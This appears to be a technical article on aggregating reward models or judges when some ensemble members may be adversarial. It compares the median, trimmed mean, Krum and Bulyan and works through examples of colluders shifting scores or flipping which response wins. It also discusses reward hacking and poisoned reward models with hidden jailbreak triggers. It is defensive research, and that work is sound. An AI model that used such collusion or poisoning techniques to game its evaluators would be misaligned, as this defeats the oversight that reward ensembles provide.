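# Aggregating reward models when some members of the ensemble may be adversarial

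## Reward ensembles and the ways a member can be adversarial

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a numerical score to a response to a prompt. The score is meant to predict human preference. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human judgment to train a model and to choose among its outputs. A language model instructed to grade responses, called a "judge", can do the same job. According to *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), developers commonly train against judges and other cheap substitutes because human preference is too expensive to query at scale. A reward ensemble is a set of reward models or judges, called members, that score the same response. An aggregation rule turns their scores into one score or one choice. The question is whether any such rule keeps the result safe when a minority of the members are faulty or hostile.

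Training usually starts from pairwise comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses, and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model r to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over pairs in which annotators preferred y⁺ to y⁻. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

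A trained reward model can steer a language model in two ways. In best-of-K selection, the language model produces K responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead trains the language model to increase its expected score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Both methods favor responses that score high, whether because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. Gaining score through such errors is called reward hacking.

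Combining several models is a natural defense. If the members make different mistakes, a bad response that one of them overrates will get low scores from the others. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of five improved on single models but did not eliminate reward hacking. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) summarizes several early studies similarly, saying that ensembles can slow reward hacking but do not prevent it. The members in the Eisenstein experiments were all honest, in the sense that they were trained to give correct scores. An adversarial member is a harder case, and adding up or comparing the scores is difficult even without one.

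### Offsets and the need for a common scale

Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. The reward models r(x, y) and r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x) fit any set of preference data equally well, because C(x) depends only on the prompt and cancels in every comparison. A single score therefore has no probabilistic meaning of its own, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

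With one reward model, the offset C(x) does little harm. Best-of-K selection compares responses to the same prompt, so the offset cancels. In reinforcement learning, the offset adds the same amount to the reward for every response to a prompt, so the best policy stays the same. But Eisenstein and colleagues note that if the members of an ensemble have different offsets, order statistics such as the median and the minimum become meaningless.

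Suppose model A scores response 1 two points above response 2, while model B scores response 2 one point above response 1. The aggregation rule takes the lower of the two models' scores for each response, which is cautious in principle.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B with offset +5 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Model B with offset −5 | −5 | −4 | 2 |
| Minimum, B's offset +5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
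| Minimum, B's offset −5 | −5 | −4 | 2 |
| Minimum after centering both models | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |

The two versions of B fit the training data equally well, yet the winner changes with the offset because the minimum takes both responses' scores from whichever model scores lower on this prompt. A median of three has the same defect. If the offsets are far apart, the median always equals the middle model's score, and if that model is adversarial, it alone determines the winner. The mean avoids this problem because offsets shift the average equally for both responses (response 1 leads by half a point in either version), but it has a worse weakness, which is its sensitivity to outliers.

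Eisenstein and colleagues fix the offset during training. They add a small penalty on the sum of the two scores in each pair, so that the quantity to minimize becomes

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

with η a small positive number. The first term depends only on the difference and the second only on the sum, so the penalty can pull each pair toward a total of zero without disturbing the gap. In the example, A's scores become 1 and −1, B's become −0.5 and 0.5, and the minimum selects response 1 whatever the original offsets were. On new prompts the correction holds only as far as the model generalizes. Nor can anyone assume that a downloaded reward model has it: in Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* documentation for TRL, a widely used training library, the penalty is an option with a recommended weight of 0.01, and it is off by default. Reward models that learn from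 ratings of single responses, instead of pairs, do not have this problem.

Centering doesn't remove differences in spread, so a member whose scores range over 20 points will still outweigh one whose scores range over 2. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) subtract a mean from each judge's scores and divide by a scale factor, both estimated on separate calibration data. They warn that this global adjustment does not automatically remove offsets on individual prompts. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) normalizes each of three reward signals separately, using its mean and standard deviation over the current batch. Neither method defends against an adversary. Adjustment from calibration data misses a member that scores normally on that data and abnormally elsewhere. After normalization over the batch,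 a member that concentrates its extreme scores on a few responses still has large scores on those responses.

Centering also has a drawback when reward models are used to filter training data across many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, scored responses to 378 prompts, kept the top 30% of the whole pool, and compared raw scores with scores centered by subtracting each prompt's average. Rankings within each prompt were identical, but for all six reward models in the main comparison, the centered scores selected less helpful responses, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The per-prompt offset, which training does not determine, evidently carries some information about which prompts have good answers. Centering loses nothing when choosing among answers to one prompt, which is the main concern with ensembles.

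### From noise to shared error

Even when scores are on a common scale, ensemble members can fail in several ways, and an aggregation rule that handles one kind of failure may not handle another.

Random noise is the mildest problem a member can have. Each member's score misses the true quality by an independent error that averages to zero, and the mean of n members has an error variance n times smaller than a single member's. Some apparent noise is disagreement among people. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *DARC* that annotators disagree for systematic reasons, so a rule that discards unusual scores may discard a minority's actual preference.

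A wild outlier is a score far outside the normal range, whether from a software bug, an unfamiliar input or sabotage. A single one can ruin a mean. If four members give 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, a fifth can set the average to 10 by submitting 48. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove more generally that a single adversary can force any weighted sum with nonzero weights to any value it chooses. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) cites a proof that contamination can also bias the mean score of a panel of judges without limit.

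Colluding members coordinate their scores toward one aim, so some can help disguise others. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a rule that picks the output with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. The rule withstands one adversary but not two, because one can submit an extreme value that shifts the average away from the honest outputs, and the other can submit that shifted average, which the rule then picks. Colluders may also avoid extreme values by each shifting their scores in the same direction by an ordinary amount, which leaves no outlier to remove.

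A subtly misaligned member gives normal scores on almost everything but leans toward a wrong outcome on some responses. Research on data poisoning shows how an attacker might produce one. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), an annotator slips mislabeled comparisons into a reward model's training data. The annotator wants a hidden trigger to cause harmful behavior, and wants behavior to stay safe without the trigger so that the attack is hard to detect. The attack in *GREAT* (2025) targets a natural category of prompts, violent requests in an angry tone, and leaves behavior on other prompts intact. A gap in the training data could have a similar effect without any attacker. Average accuracy is a poor test for such a member, because errors on one prompt in a hundred lower it by at most one percentage point.

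Finally, honest members can err together. Models with similar training data tend to overrate the same things, such as answers in the form of lists, and averaging does not remove a shared error. It is also hard for an aggregation rule to detect, because a member that is right looks like an outlier from the consensus. Shared errors also reduce the number of adversaries needed to form a majority. In an ensemble of seven, two adversarial members are well short of a majority, but if two honest members overrate the same bad response, four of the seven favor it.

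### The Byzantine assumption

The standard way to reason about hostile members comes from distributed computing. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while traitors may do anything. The designer therefore assumes nothing about the form a Byzantine fault takes, and the term covers crashes, random malfunctions and deliberate lies.

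"The Byzantine Generals Problem" is best known for showing that generals who exchange unsigned messages can guarantee agreement only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal. The bound arises because a traitor can send different messages to different generals. It does not apply to reward ensembles, whose members all report to one central aggregator. If the aggregator takes the median, the result stays within the range of honest scores as long as a majority of members are honest.

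Two other features of the original setting matter more. Lamport and colleagues observe that majority voting in computers relies on all working processors giving the same output for the same input. Honest reward models constantly disagree, which makes an adversarial one harder to detect. Lamport and colleagues also want to prevent a small number of traitors from causing a bad plan, but they leave "bad plan" undefined because it is hard to formalize. They argue instead that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither option could be called bad. That argument fails for reward models because honest members may split almost evenly between a harmless response and a harmful one that is well written.

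Blanchard and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning, where many worker computers send proposed updates to a central server. Their adversaries have access to the aggregation rule and the other workers' proposals, and can cooperate. In an ensemble, an adversarial member likewise has access to the prompt, all the candidate responses, the aggregation rule and the honest scores before it sets its own. It can change only its own scores, not the honest scores or the aggregator. The designer assumes that at most f members are adversarial. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) applies the same idea to networks in which separate parties evaluate outputs, treating malicious evaluators as Byzantine workers.

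A real reward model probably has less power than this, since it normally computes its score without access to the others. But two members trained on the same poisoned data could favor the same responses without communicating, and reinforcement learning can find those responses. The worst-case assumption covers these cases without anyone having to predict them.

*RoPoLL* (2026), a study of robust judge panels, notes that Byzantine machine learning deals with tens to thousands of workers over many rounds, while a panel has perhaps 3 to 13 judges and aggregates only once. It adds that the set of faulty judges can change with each prompt and response. In a panel of five, one bad judge is 20% of the panel. Aggregating once fits evaluation better than training, because small biases can accumulate when reinforcement learning uses the ensemble's score at every step.

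### Three aims of aggregation

A claim that an aggregation rule is "robust" can refer to a bounded score, an accurate score or a safe choice of response. Afrin and Shihab's breakdown of a calibrated score helps to keep them apart. For member j,

score = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, y)

where q is the true quality, b_j is the member's offset on the prompt, and e_j is an error that varies with the response.

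A score is bounded if adversarial members cannot push it beyond some limit, usually set by the honest scores. It is accurate if it is close to q. If every honest member overrates a response, the aggregate can be bounded and still wrong. A choice is safe if the response with the highest aggregate score is acceptable, which does not always require accurate scores. For example, if every aggregate score is three points too high, the same response is still chosen. Sun (2024) argues on similar grounds in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly.

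However, bounding each score does not ensure that the safe response is chosen. Suppose one honest member scores a safe response 0.5 and a harmful one 0.4, and another scores them 0.8 and 0.6, so both rank the safe response higher. A third, adversarial member scores them 0 and 1. The medians are 0.5 for the safe response and 0.6 for the harmful one, so the harmful one wins, even though each median is an honest member's score. Anyone selecting responses needs the safe one to win, and a theorem about bounded scores is at most a step toward that.

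### What each kind of evidence can establish

Proofs cover every possible behavior of the adversary, including attacks nobody has tried, as long as their assumptions hold. But they may guarantee less than one would like. For example, the robustness coefficient of Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, compares the aggregate's worst-case squared distance from the honest average with the variance among honest members, but does not measure whether the honest average is right.

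In experiments with planted faults, researchers corrupt some members on purpose, so they know which ones are bad and can measure the damage exactly. The results hold for the attacks they try, but a cleverer attack might do more damage. Experiments that optimize a language model against an ensemble reveal which errors the search finds, including ones no designer anticipated, but if all the members are honest, these experiments cannot show how well a hostile minority would do. Measurements of existing models test the assumption behind most of the proofs, that honest members err more or less independently. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* cites one such estimate, by Kohli, in which a panel of nine judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. That estimate describes the models and tasks in the sample, and it cannot by itself distinguish collusion from errors the models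 share because they were trained on the same data.

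## Proofs about median, trimmed mean and Krum: what the breakdown points guarantee

Most theorems about robust aggregation come from distributed training, where the values to be combined are gradients, which are lists of numbers giving the direction in which to adjust a model's parameters. A reward score can be treated as a list with one entry, so the same aggregation rules and most of the proofs also apply to an ensemble of reward models.

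The oldest measure of a rule's robustness is its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted members that can move the aggregate without limit. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to work by Hampel in 1968 and 1971, and the simple finite-sample version to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. Some statisticians instead use the largest fraction that cannot move the aggregate without limit. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, therefore gives the mean a breakdown point of 0, where the definition above gives 1/n for an ensemble of n members. Stating the number of corrupted members directly avoids this ambiguity. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the members' scores for a response.

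| Rule | Aggregate | Adversaries tolerated | With 7 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n | none | 0 |
| Median | the middle score, or the average of the middle two | f < n/2 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | the mean after removing the t lowest and t highest scores | f ≤ t, where t < n/2 | 2 if t = 2 |
| Krum | the score with the smallest summed squared distance to its n − f − 2 nearest others | f ≤ (n − 3)/2 | 2 |
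| Geometric median | the point y that minimizes ‖y − x₁‖ + … + ‖y − xₙ‖ | f < n/2 | 3 |

A single adversary can move the mean to any value, which is a special case of Blanchard and colleagues' result on weighted sums. The trimmed mean drops the t highest and t lowest scores and averages the rest, so it stays within the range of the honest scores as long as there are at most t adversaries. If t + 1 adversaries submit the same huge number, one copy survives the cut and makes the average huge too. With t = 0 the trimmed mean is the plain mean, and with the largest possible t it is the median.

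*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines the median and trimmed mean of vectors one coordinate at a time, which for an ensemble means one response at a time. The geometric median instead treats each member's scores on many responses as one point, and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. On a single response, it is the same as the ordinary median.

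Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, always returns one member's submission unchanged. For each member i it computes

D(i) = the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over the n − f − 2 members j nearest to i

and returns the score of the member with the smallest D. Blanchard and colleagues left out the most distant members so that one colluder cannot help another by dragging the average away. The neighborhood must also be too large for the colluders to fill on their own. In an ensemble of five with two colluders, n − f − 2 is 1, so two colluders that submit the same number have D = 0 wherever they put it. The proof for Krum therefore requires n ≥ 2f + 3. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyzes a variant that counts one more neighbor and tolerates any f below n/2.

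No reasonable rule can tolerate half the members being adversarial. Suppose the adversarial half copies the honest scores and adds a million to each. The scores alone can't show which half is honest, so any rule must land far from the honest scores either when the lower half is honest or when the higher half is. Loh notes that the median has the highest possible breakdown point among all rules for which adding a constant to every input adds the same constant to the output. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proves a breakdown point of 1/2 for a wider family that includes the median. But Loh also calls the breakdown point a "very rough notion", since it doesn't depend on how the data are distributed. An aggregate can also be wrong enough to cause harm while its error is still bounded.

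### The range guarantee

If fewer than half of the members are adversarial, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest scores, which is a stronger guarantee than finiteness alone.

If the number of members n is odd, at least (n + 1)/2 scores, including the median itself, are at or above the median. That is more than f, so at least one of them belongs to an honest member, and the median cannot exceed the highest honest score. By the same argument, at least one honest score is at or below the median, so the median cannot be lower than the lowest honest score. If n is even, the same reasoning places both middle scores, and therefore their average, within the honest range. The trimmed mean with t ≥ f also lies within this range, because every score left after trimming has at least f scores on either side of it and therefore lies within the range itself.

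The argument holds whatever the adversaries know and however they coordinate. Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, checked it on robot controllers that combine up to eight overlapping predictions of the same movement, some of which Jiang corrupted by attacking the camera images. At all 53,704 timesteps where fewer than half of the predictions were corrupt, the median stayed within the range of the clean predictions. The mean left that range at 81% to 93% of those timesteps, depending on the setup. When exactly half were corrupt, the median left the range 71% to 84% of the time, because it then averages the two middle values, one of which is corrupt. Adding one member to an odd-numbered ensemble therefore doesn't increase the number of adversaries it tolerates, so six members tolerate two adversaries, the same as five.

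The guarantee is tighter when there are fewer adversaries. Adding f adversarial scores shifts the rank of each honest score by at most f places, so the k-th smallest of all n scores lies between the (k − f)-th and the k-th smallest honest score. With seven members and two adversaries, the median (k = 4) lies between the second and the fourth of the five honest scores. With three adversaries, it can be anywhere from the lowest to the highest of the four honest scores. The median has not broken down even then, but the adversaries can choose which honest member's score it equals.

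*Fall of Empires* (2019) shows how that freedom can do damage, using an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two Byzantine ones, −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is an honest value but has the opposite sign from the honest mean of 0.1. In training, a gradient with the wrong sign moves the model in the wrong direction. The same freedom let one adversary in three reverse a shared honest preference in the earlier example of a safe and a harmful response.

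### Inflation against veto

The median protects equally against inflated and deflated scores. A designer may care more about inflated scores, because they can get a harmful response selected or reinforced, while a deflated score may only make the system miss a good answer. The obvious remedy is to use a lower order statistic, such as the minimum or the second-smallest score.

Suppose an ensemble uses the k-th smallest of its n scores as the aggregate. If at most n − k members are adversarial, at least k are honest, so the aggregate cannot exceed the k-th smallest honest score. Raising it without limit therefore takes n − k + 1 adversaries. If fewer than k members are adversarial, at least one of the k lowest scores is honest, so the aggregate cannot fall below the lowest honest score, and lowering it without limit takes k adversaries.

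| Order statistic of 7 scores | Adversaries needed to inflate it without limit | Adversaries needed to deflate it without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum (k = 1) | 7 | 1 |
| Second-smallest | 6 | 2 |
| Third-smallest | 5 | 3 |
| Median (k = 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum (k = 7) | 1 | 7 |

The two numbers add up to n + 1, so more protection in one direction means less in the other. The minimum resists inflation even if all members but one are adversarial, which no majority-based rule can do, but it also lets a single member veto any response. To limit f adversaries in both directions, the designer must choose k from f + 1 to n − f. With seven members and two adversaries, the designer can use the third-, fourth- or fifth-smallest score, and the third-smallest is the most cautious.

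The minimum's protection also depends on how accurately the honest member scores the response. If six of seven members collude to inflate the score and the seventh overrates the response by accident, the minimum is too high.

### Two colluders among seven

A numerical example shows differences that are not visible from the breakdown points alone. Five honest members score a response 0.2, 1.5, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.9, with a mean of 2.0, and two colluders try to raise the aggregate score. In a crude attack, both submit 100, and in a subtle one, both submit 3.5, which is below the highest honest score.

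| Rule | Both colluders at 100 | Both colluders at 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30.00 | 2.43 |
| Median | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Trimmed mean (t = 2) | 2.77 | 2.63 |
| Krum | 1.50 | 3.50 |

The crude attack badly distorts the mean, but the other rules' results stay within one point of 2.0. The subtle attack barely moves the mean, but Krum returns the number the colluders submitted. For Krum with n = 7 and f = 2, each member's D is the sum of its three smallest squared distances to other members.

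| Member's score | D with colluders at 100 | D with colluders at 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.77 | 9.77 |
| 1.5 | **2.75** | 2.75 |
| 2.0 | 3.65 | 2.66 |
| 2.4 | 3.22 | 2.18 |
| 3.9 | 11.62 | 2.57 |
| Each colluder | 18,760.97 | **1.37** |

At 3.5, a colluder's three nearest members are its partner, also at 3.5, and the honest members at 3.9 and 2.4, so its Krum score is 0² + 0.4² + 1.1² = 1.37. The lowest-scoring honest member, at 2.4, has a score of 0.4² + 0.9² + 1.1² = 2.18, so Krum selects a colluder. Krum favors members that are close to others, and because honest members rarely agree exactly, colluders gain an advantage by duplicating each other.

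The colluders could do better still by moving Krum's result to either end of the honest range. Krum returns 3.9 if both submit 3.9, and 0.2 if both submit 0.2. Whatever they submit, they cannot raise the median above 2.4 or the trimmed mean above 2.77. The Krum variant that counts four neighbors would return 2.4 under the subtle attack, so the outcome also depends on how many neighbors Krum counts, which is easy to overlook.

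Krum does not even guarantee that its output lies within the range of the honest scores. For example, six honest members might give scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, while three colluders give 5. Nine members are enough for f = 3, and each D is the sum of squared distances to the four nearest other scores. A colluder's D is 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The honest members at 4 each have a D of 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the other honest members have at least 7. The colluders have the lowest D, so Krum returns 5, which is one point above the highest honest score, while the median is 4.

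These results are consistent with Blanchard and colleagues' theorem, which allows Krum to pick an adversarial submission but guarantees that any it picks is about as close to the honest submissions as they are to each other. The guarantee requires the honest members' noise to be small compared with the length of the true gradient. In one dimension, with seven members and two adversaries, the noise must have a standard deviation below about 1/7.3 of the true value. That ratio is meaningful for a gradient, because a gradient of zero means there is nothing left to adjust, but a reward score has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every score would satisfy the condition without making the ensemble any safer, so this part of the theorem does not carry over to reward scores.

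### Krum on many responses, and Bulyan

When Krum runs on one response at a time, it may select a different member for each. It can also run once on vectors that each contain one member's scores on many responses. It then selects one member and adopts all its scores. The resulting ranking is coherent because it comes from a single member, but if that member is adversarial, an adversary has set every score.

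Distances between long vectors also make it easier to hide a large error. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) points out that two vectors that differ slightly in every coordinate can be as far apart as two that differ greatly in only one. A subtly misaligned member differs from honest members in the second way. Suppose members score 100 responses, and honest scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The squared distance between two honest members is then about 100 × 2 × 0.25 = 50. A colluder that submits the honest average everywhere is at a squared distance of only about 25 from each honest member. It can therefore add an error of 5 points (5² = 25) on a single response and still be about as close to honest members as they are to each other. That error is ten times the standard deviation of honest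 errors, and the largest error that can be hidden this way grows with the square root of the number of responses.

El Mhamdi and colleagues offer a repair called Bulyan. It first applies Krum repeatedly, removing the chosen member each time, until it has selected n − 2f members. Then, for each coordinate, it averages the n − 4f selected values nearest to their median. This second step examines each response separately, so it excludes an outlying score on a single response. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that with d coordinates, Bulyan reduces the adversary's leeway in each one from the order of √d to the order of 1/√d.

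However, Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3 members to tolerate f adversaries, which means seven members for one adversary and eleven for two. A typical panel of judges could therefore tolerate two at most. Taking the median or trimmed mean of each response's scores also avoids the problem of hidden errors, and it needs fewer members.

### Error bounds and honest disagreement

Staying within the honest range is a weak promise when the range is wide. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, instead bound the distance from the aggregate to the honest average. They define a rule as (f, κ)-robust if, for every set S of n − f members,

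(aggregate − mean of S)² ≤ κ × (variance of S)

Nobody knows which members are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every set of that size. A smaller κ means better protection.

For the trimmed mean with t = f, they prove the inequality with

κ = 6f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f))

The proof relies mainly on the fact that any adversarial score that survives trimming lies between two honest scores that were trimmed. It is therefore no further from the honest mean than the more distant of those two, so the total error is at most a multiple of the honest members' deviations. For seven members and two adversaries, κ is 6.67. The honest variance in the example is 1.45, so the bound allows an error of √(6.67 × 1.45) = 3.1 points. This bound is very loose, because two colluders in the example can move the trimmed mean at most 0.77 points from the honest mean.

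Bareilles and colleagues argue that several such bounds are loose, although earlier work considered them tight, and propose characterizing a rule by the smallest κ that works. For the trimmed mean, this κ can be found by sorting the scores. Counting from the lowest, the surviving scores have ranks f + 1 to n − f, and each is at most the honest score of the same rank. The trimmed mean is therefore at most the average of the n − 2f highest honest scores and, by symmetry, at least the average of the n − 2f lowest. The average of n − 2f numbers chosen from n − f differs from the overall mean by at most √(f/(n − 2f)) standard deviations. The smallest κ is therefore f/(n − 2f), or 0.67 in the example, which is a tenth of the published value.

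No rule can do better, as Allouah and colleagues prove with a simple case. Suppose five members score a response 0 and two score it 1. If the two who scored it 1 are the colluders, the honest members' variance is 0, and the aggregate has to be 0. But the colluders could also be two of the members who scored it 0. The honest mean is then 0.4 and the honest variance 0.24, so an aggregate of 0 has a squared error of 0.16, or 0.67 times the variance. In a reward ensemble, the two dissenters might be colluders or the only members to detect a real merit in the response, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

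By the same sorting argument, the smallest κ for the median of an odd number of scores is (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1), which is 1.5 for seven members and two adversaries. Bareilles and colleagues prove that Krum's coefficient is at least this large and at most 9.7. In the worst case over all possible scores, the trimmed mean is therefore 0.82 honest standard deviations from the honest mean, the median is 1.22, and Krum is at least 1.22. The order can differ for particular scores. With the seven scores above, the median moves less than the trimmed mean.

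The difference between the rules grows with the size of the ensemble. If 50 honest members report −1, another 50 report 1, and one adversary reports 1, the adversary breaks the tie and the median is 1, one standard deviation from the honest mean of 0. The trimmed mean with t = 1 is about 0.01. Allouah and colleagues use a split of this kind to show that for the median, the geometric median and Krum, κ does not shrink toward zero as adversaries become rarer.

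Bareilles and colleagues also give the first robustness proof for MultiKrum, which averages the m members with the smallest D. Practitioners generally prefer it to Krum. In the seven-member example, with m = 5 and the four-neighbor definition, MultiKrum discards both colluders under the crude attack and so returns exactly 2.0. Under the subtle attack, it keeps both colluders, discards the honest members at 0.2 and 1.5, and returns 3.06, which is worse than the trimmed mean's 2.63.

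All of these bounds are proportional to the honest members' standard deviation, so an adversary can shift the result further when honest members disagree more. If the five honest scores were ten times closer together (1.82, 1.95, 2.00, 2.04 and 2.19), two colluders could raise the median to 2.04 at most, instead of 2.4. But designers of ensembles want members to differ so that they don't all make the same mistakes. If the honest members were near-copies of each other, colluders could barely move the result, but the honest average could itself be badly wrong. The bounds also suggest that manipulation is easiest on difficult or unusual prompts, where honest members disagree most.

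Adding members helps only up to a point. Yin and colleagues prove a lower limit on error for learning from data spread over many machines. In terms of an ensemble whose honest members have independent, unbiased errors with standard deviation σ, the limit amounts to an error of order

σ × (f/n + 1/√n)

The second term disappears as the ensemble grows, but the first stays at 0.2σ if a fifth of the members are adversarial. The trimmed mean achieves this rate. The median has an additional error term that depends on skewness, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, warn that such rates omit constant factors, which matter a great deal in practice. Their attack raised the error of a digit classifier trained with Krum from 0.11 to 0.75.

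### "A Little Is Enough" and later replies

The early proofs and attacks focused on adversaries that submit extreme values. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed how much damage a group can do with ordinary values, and its attack has been a standard test since. The colluders estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values from their own data alone. They calculate how many honest workers they need to form a majority, then find the largest shift z that at least that many honest workers will probably exceed by chance, and all submit μ + zσ.

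In Baruch and colleagues' example, 24 of 50 workers are corrupt, so they need two more for a majority. Under a normal distribution, about 4% of honest values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, which would be about two workers in 50. The corrupt workers therefore submit μ + 1.75σ, which probably becomes the median.

The experiments trained small image classifiers on 51 workers. With about a fifth of them corrupt and a shift of one standard deviation, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, fell from its baseline of 59.6% by the following proportions:

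| Aggregation rule | Relative fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

The undefended mean did best because it diluted the shift with all the honest values. Krum did worst because it selected the colluders' submission outright, as in the seven-member example, and it lost 33% even with only 5% of the workers corrupt. Baruch and colleagues do not recommend the mean, since one worker sending an extreme value would ruin its result. They suggest that attackers could use one worker for that attack and the rest for small shifts.

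Small shifts can also plant a backdoor, so that a pattern in the corner of an image makes the classifier give a chosen answer. With 12 of the 51 workers corrupt, the backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of marked CIFAR-10 images under the three robust rules, and on 7% under the plain mean. Accuracy on normal images fell to between 52% and 56%. But this comparison depended on the attack's settings. In another experiment, with larger shifts on a simpler data set, the backdoor worked every time under the plain mean.

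Baruch and colleagues observe that the attack did more harm on photographs than on handwritten digits, which they attribute to greater disagreement among honest workers on the harder task. We would expect this from the bounds based on the variance among honest workers.

A small ensemble that scores each response once is less exposed in some respects. For seven members and two colluders, Baruch and colleagues' formula gives a shift of only 0.57 standard deviations. Their classifiers also trained for hundreds of passes over the data, so small biases had time to accumulate. Biases can accumulate in the same way during reinforcement learning.

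Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, construct a case with two honest participants and one adversary that copies whichever honest value it prefers. The geometric median then equals that value in every round, and the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In Jiang's robot experiments, an attacker that always pushed the median in the same direction did more harm than one that pushed it as far as possible at each step. On one task, the success rate was 65% under the first attack and 83.5% under the second, although the median never left the clean range. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, show that colluders can also use the remaining error to create false minima, where training settles far from any good solution.

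Several replies to Baruch and colleagues reduce the variation among honest submissions. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* develops an approach in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. Averaging over time removes much of the noise in honest submissions that colluders could hide behind. A prompted judge could similarly grade the same response several times and average the scores. This would not help with a conventional reward model, which gives the same response the same score each time.

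Allouah and colleagues propose nearest neighbor mixing, which replaces each submission with the average of its n − f nearest submissions, including itself, before a robust rule aggregates them. They prove this reduces κ to the order of f/n for the median, the geometric median and Krum. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 2 of 17 workers using Baruch and colleagues' attack, mixing clearly outperformed an earlier method that averages random groups. When the workers' data differed substantially, the earlier method ended near 10% accuracy, the level of guessing, with the median or the geometric median.

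Mixing helps less reliably in a small ensemble. Under the subtle attack on the seven-member ensemble, it lowers Krum's result from 3.5 to 3.06 but raises the median's from 2.4 to 2.58, because it mixes some of the colluders' scores into the honest ones.

*Bant*, by Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, does not assume an honest majority. The server tests each worker's update on a small set of trusted data and ignores any that make the model worse, so a single reliably honest worker is enough.

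## Proofs about selection: how a minority can change which response wins

The range guarantee for the median applies to each response separately, but best-of-K selection compares scores across responses. Colluders can shift every response's median within its guaranteed range, raising the score of the response they favor and lowering the scores of its rivals.

If f members of an ensemble of n = 2m + 1 collude, with f ≤ m, they can raise a response's median score as far as the (m + 1)-th smallest of the 2m + 1 − f honest scores. When f = m, this is the highest honest score.

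A bad response thus gets a high median once m + 1 − f honest members overrate it. The table gives the probability of this for seven members if each honest member has an independent 10% chance of overrating a given bad response.

| Colluders | Honest members | Honest errors needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 34.4% |

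With three adversaries, the most its breakdown point allows, a median of seven reward models fails if even one honest member is fooled. This makes the ensemble more than three times as likely to fail as a single honest member. With two adversaries, it is barely better than a single honest member. These odds are for one bad response, and colluders get many chances when the search covers many candidates.

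### A reversal that needs no honest mistake

Colluders can also make the wrong response win when no honest member prefers it. In this constructed example, response A has the same seven scores as in the earlier subtle attack, and every honest member scores B 0.5 higher than A.

| | Five honest members | Two colluders |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.2, 1.5, 2.0, 2.4, 3.9 | 3.5 each |
| Response B | 0.7, 2.0, 2.5, 2.9, 4.4 | 0.5 each |

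| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.43 | 1.93 | A |
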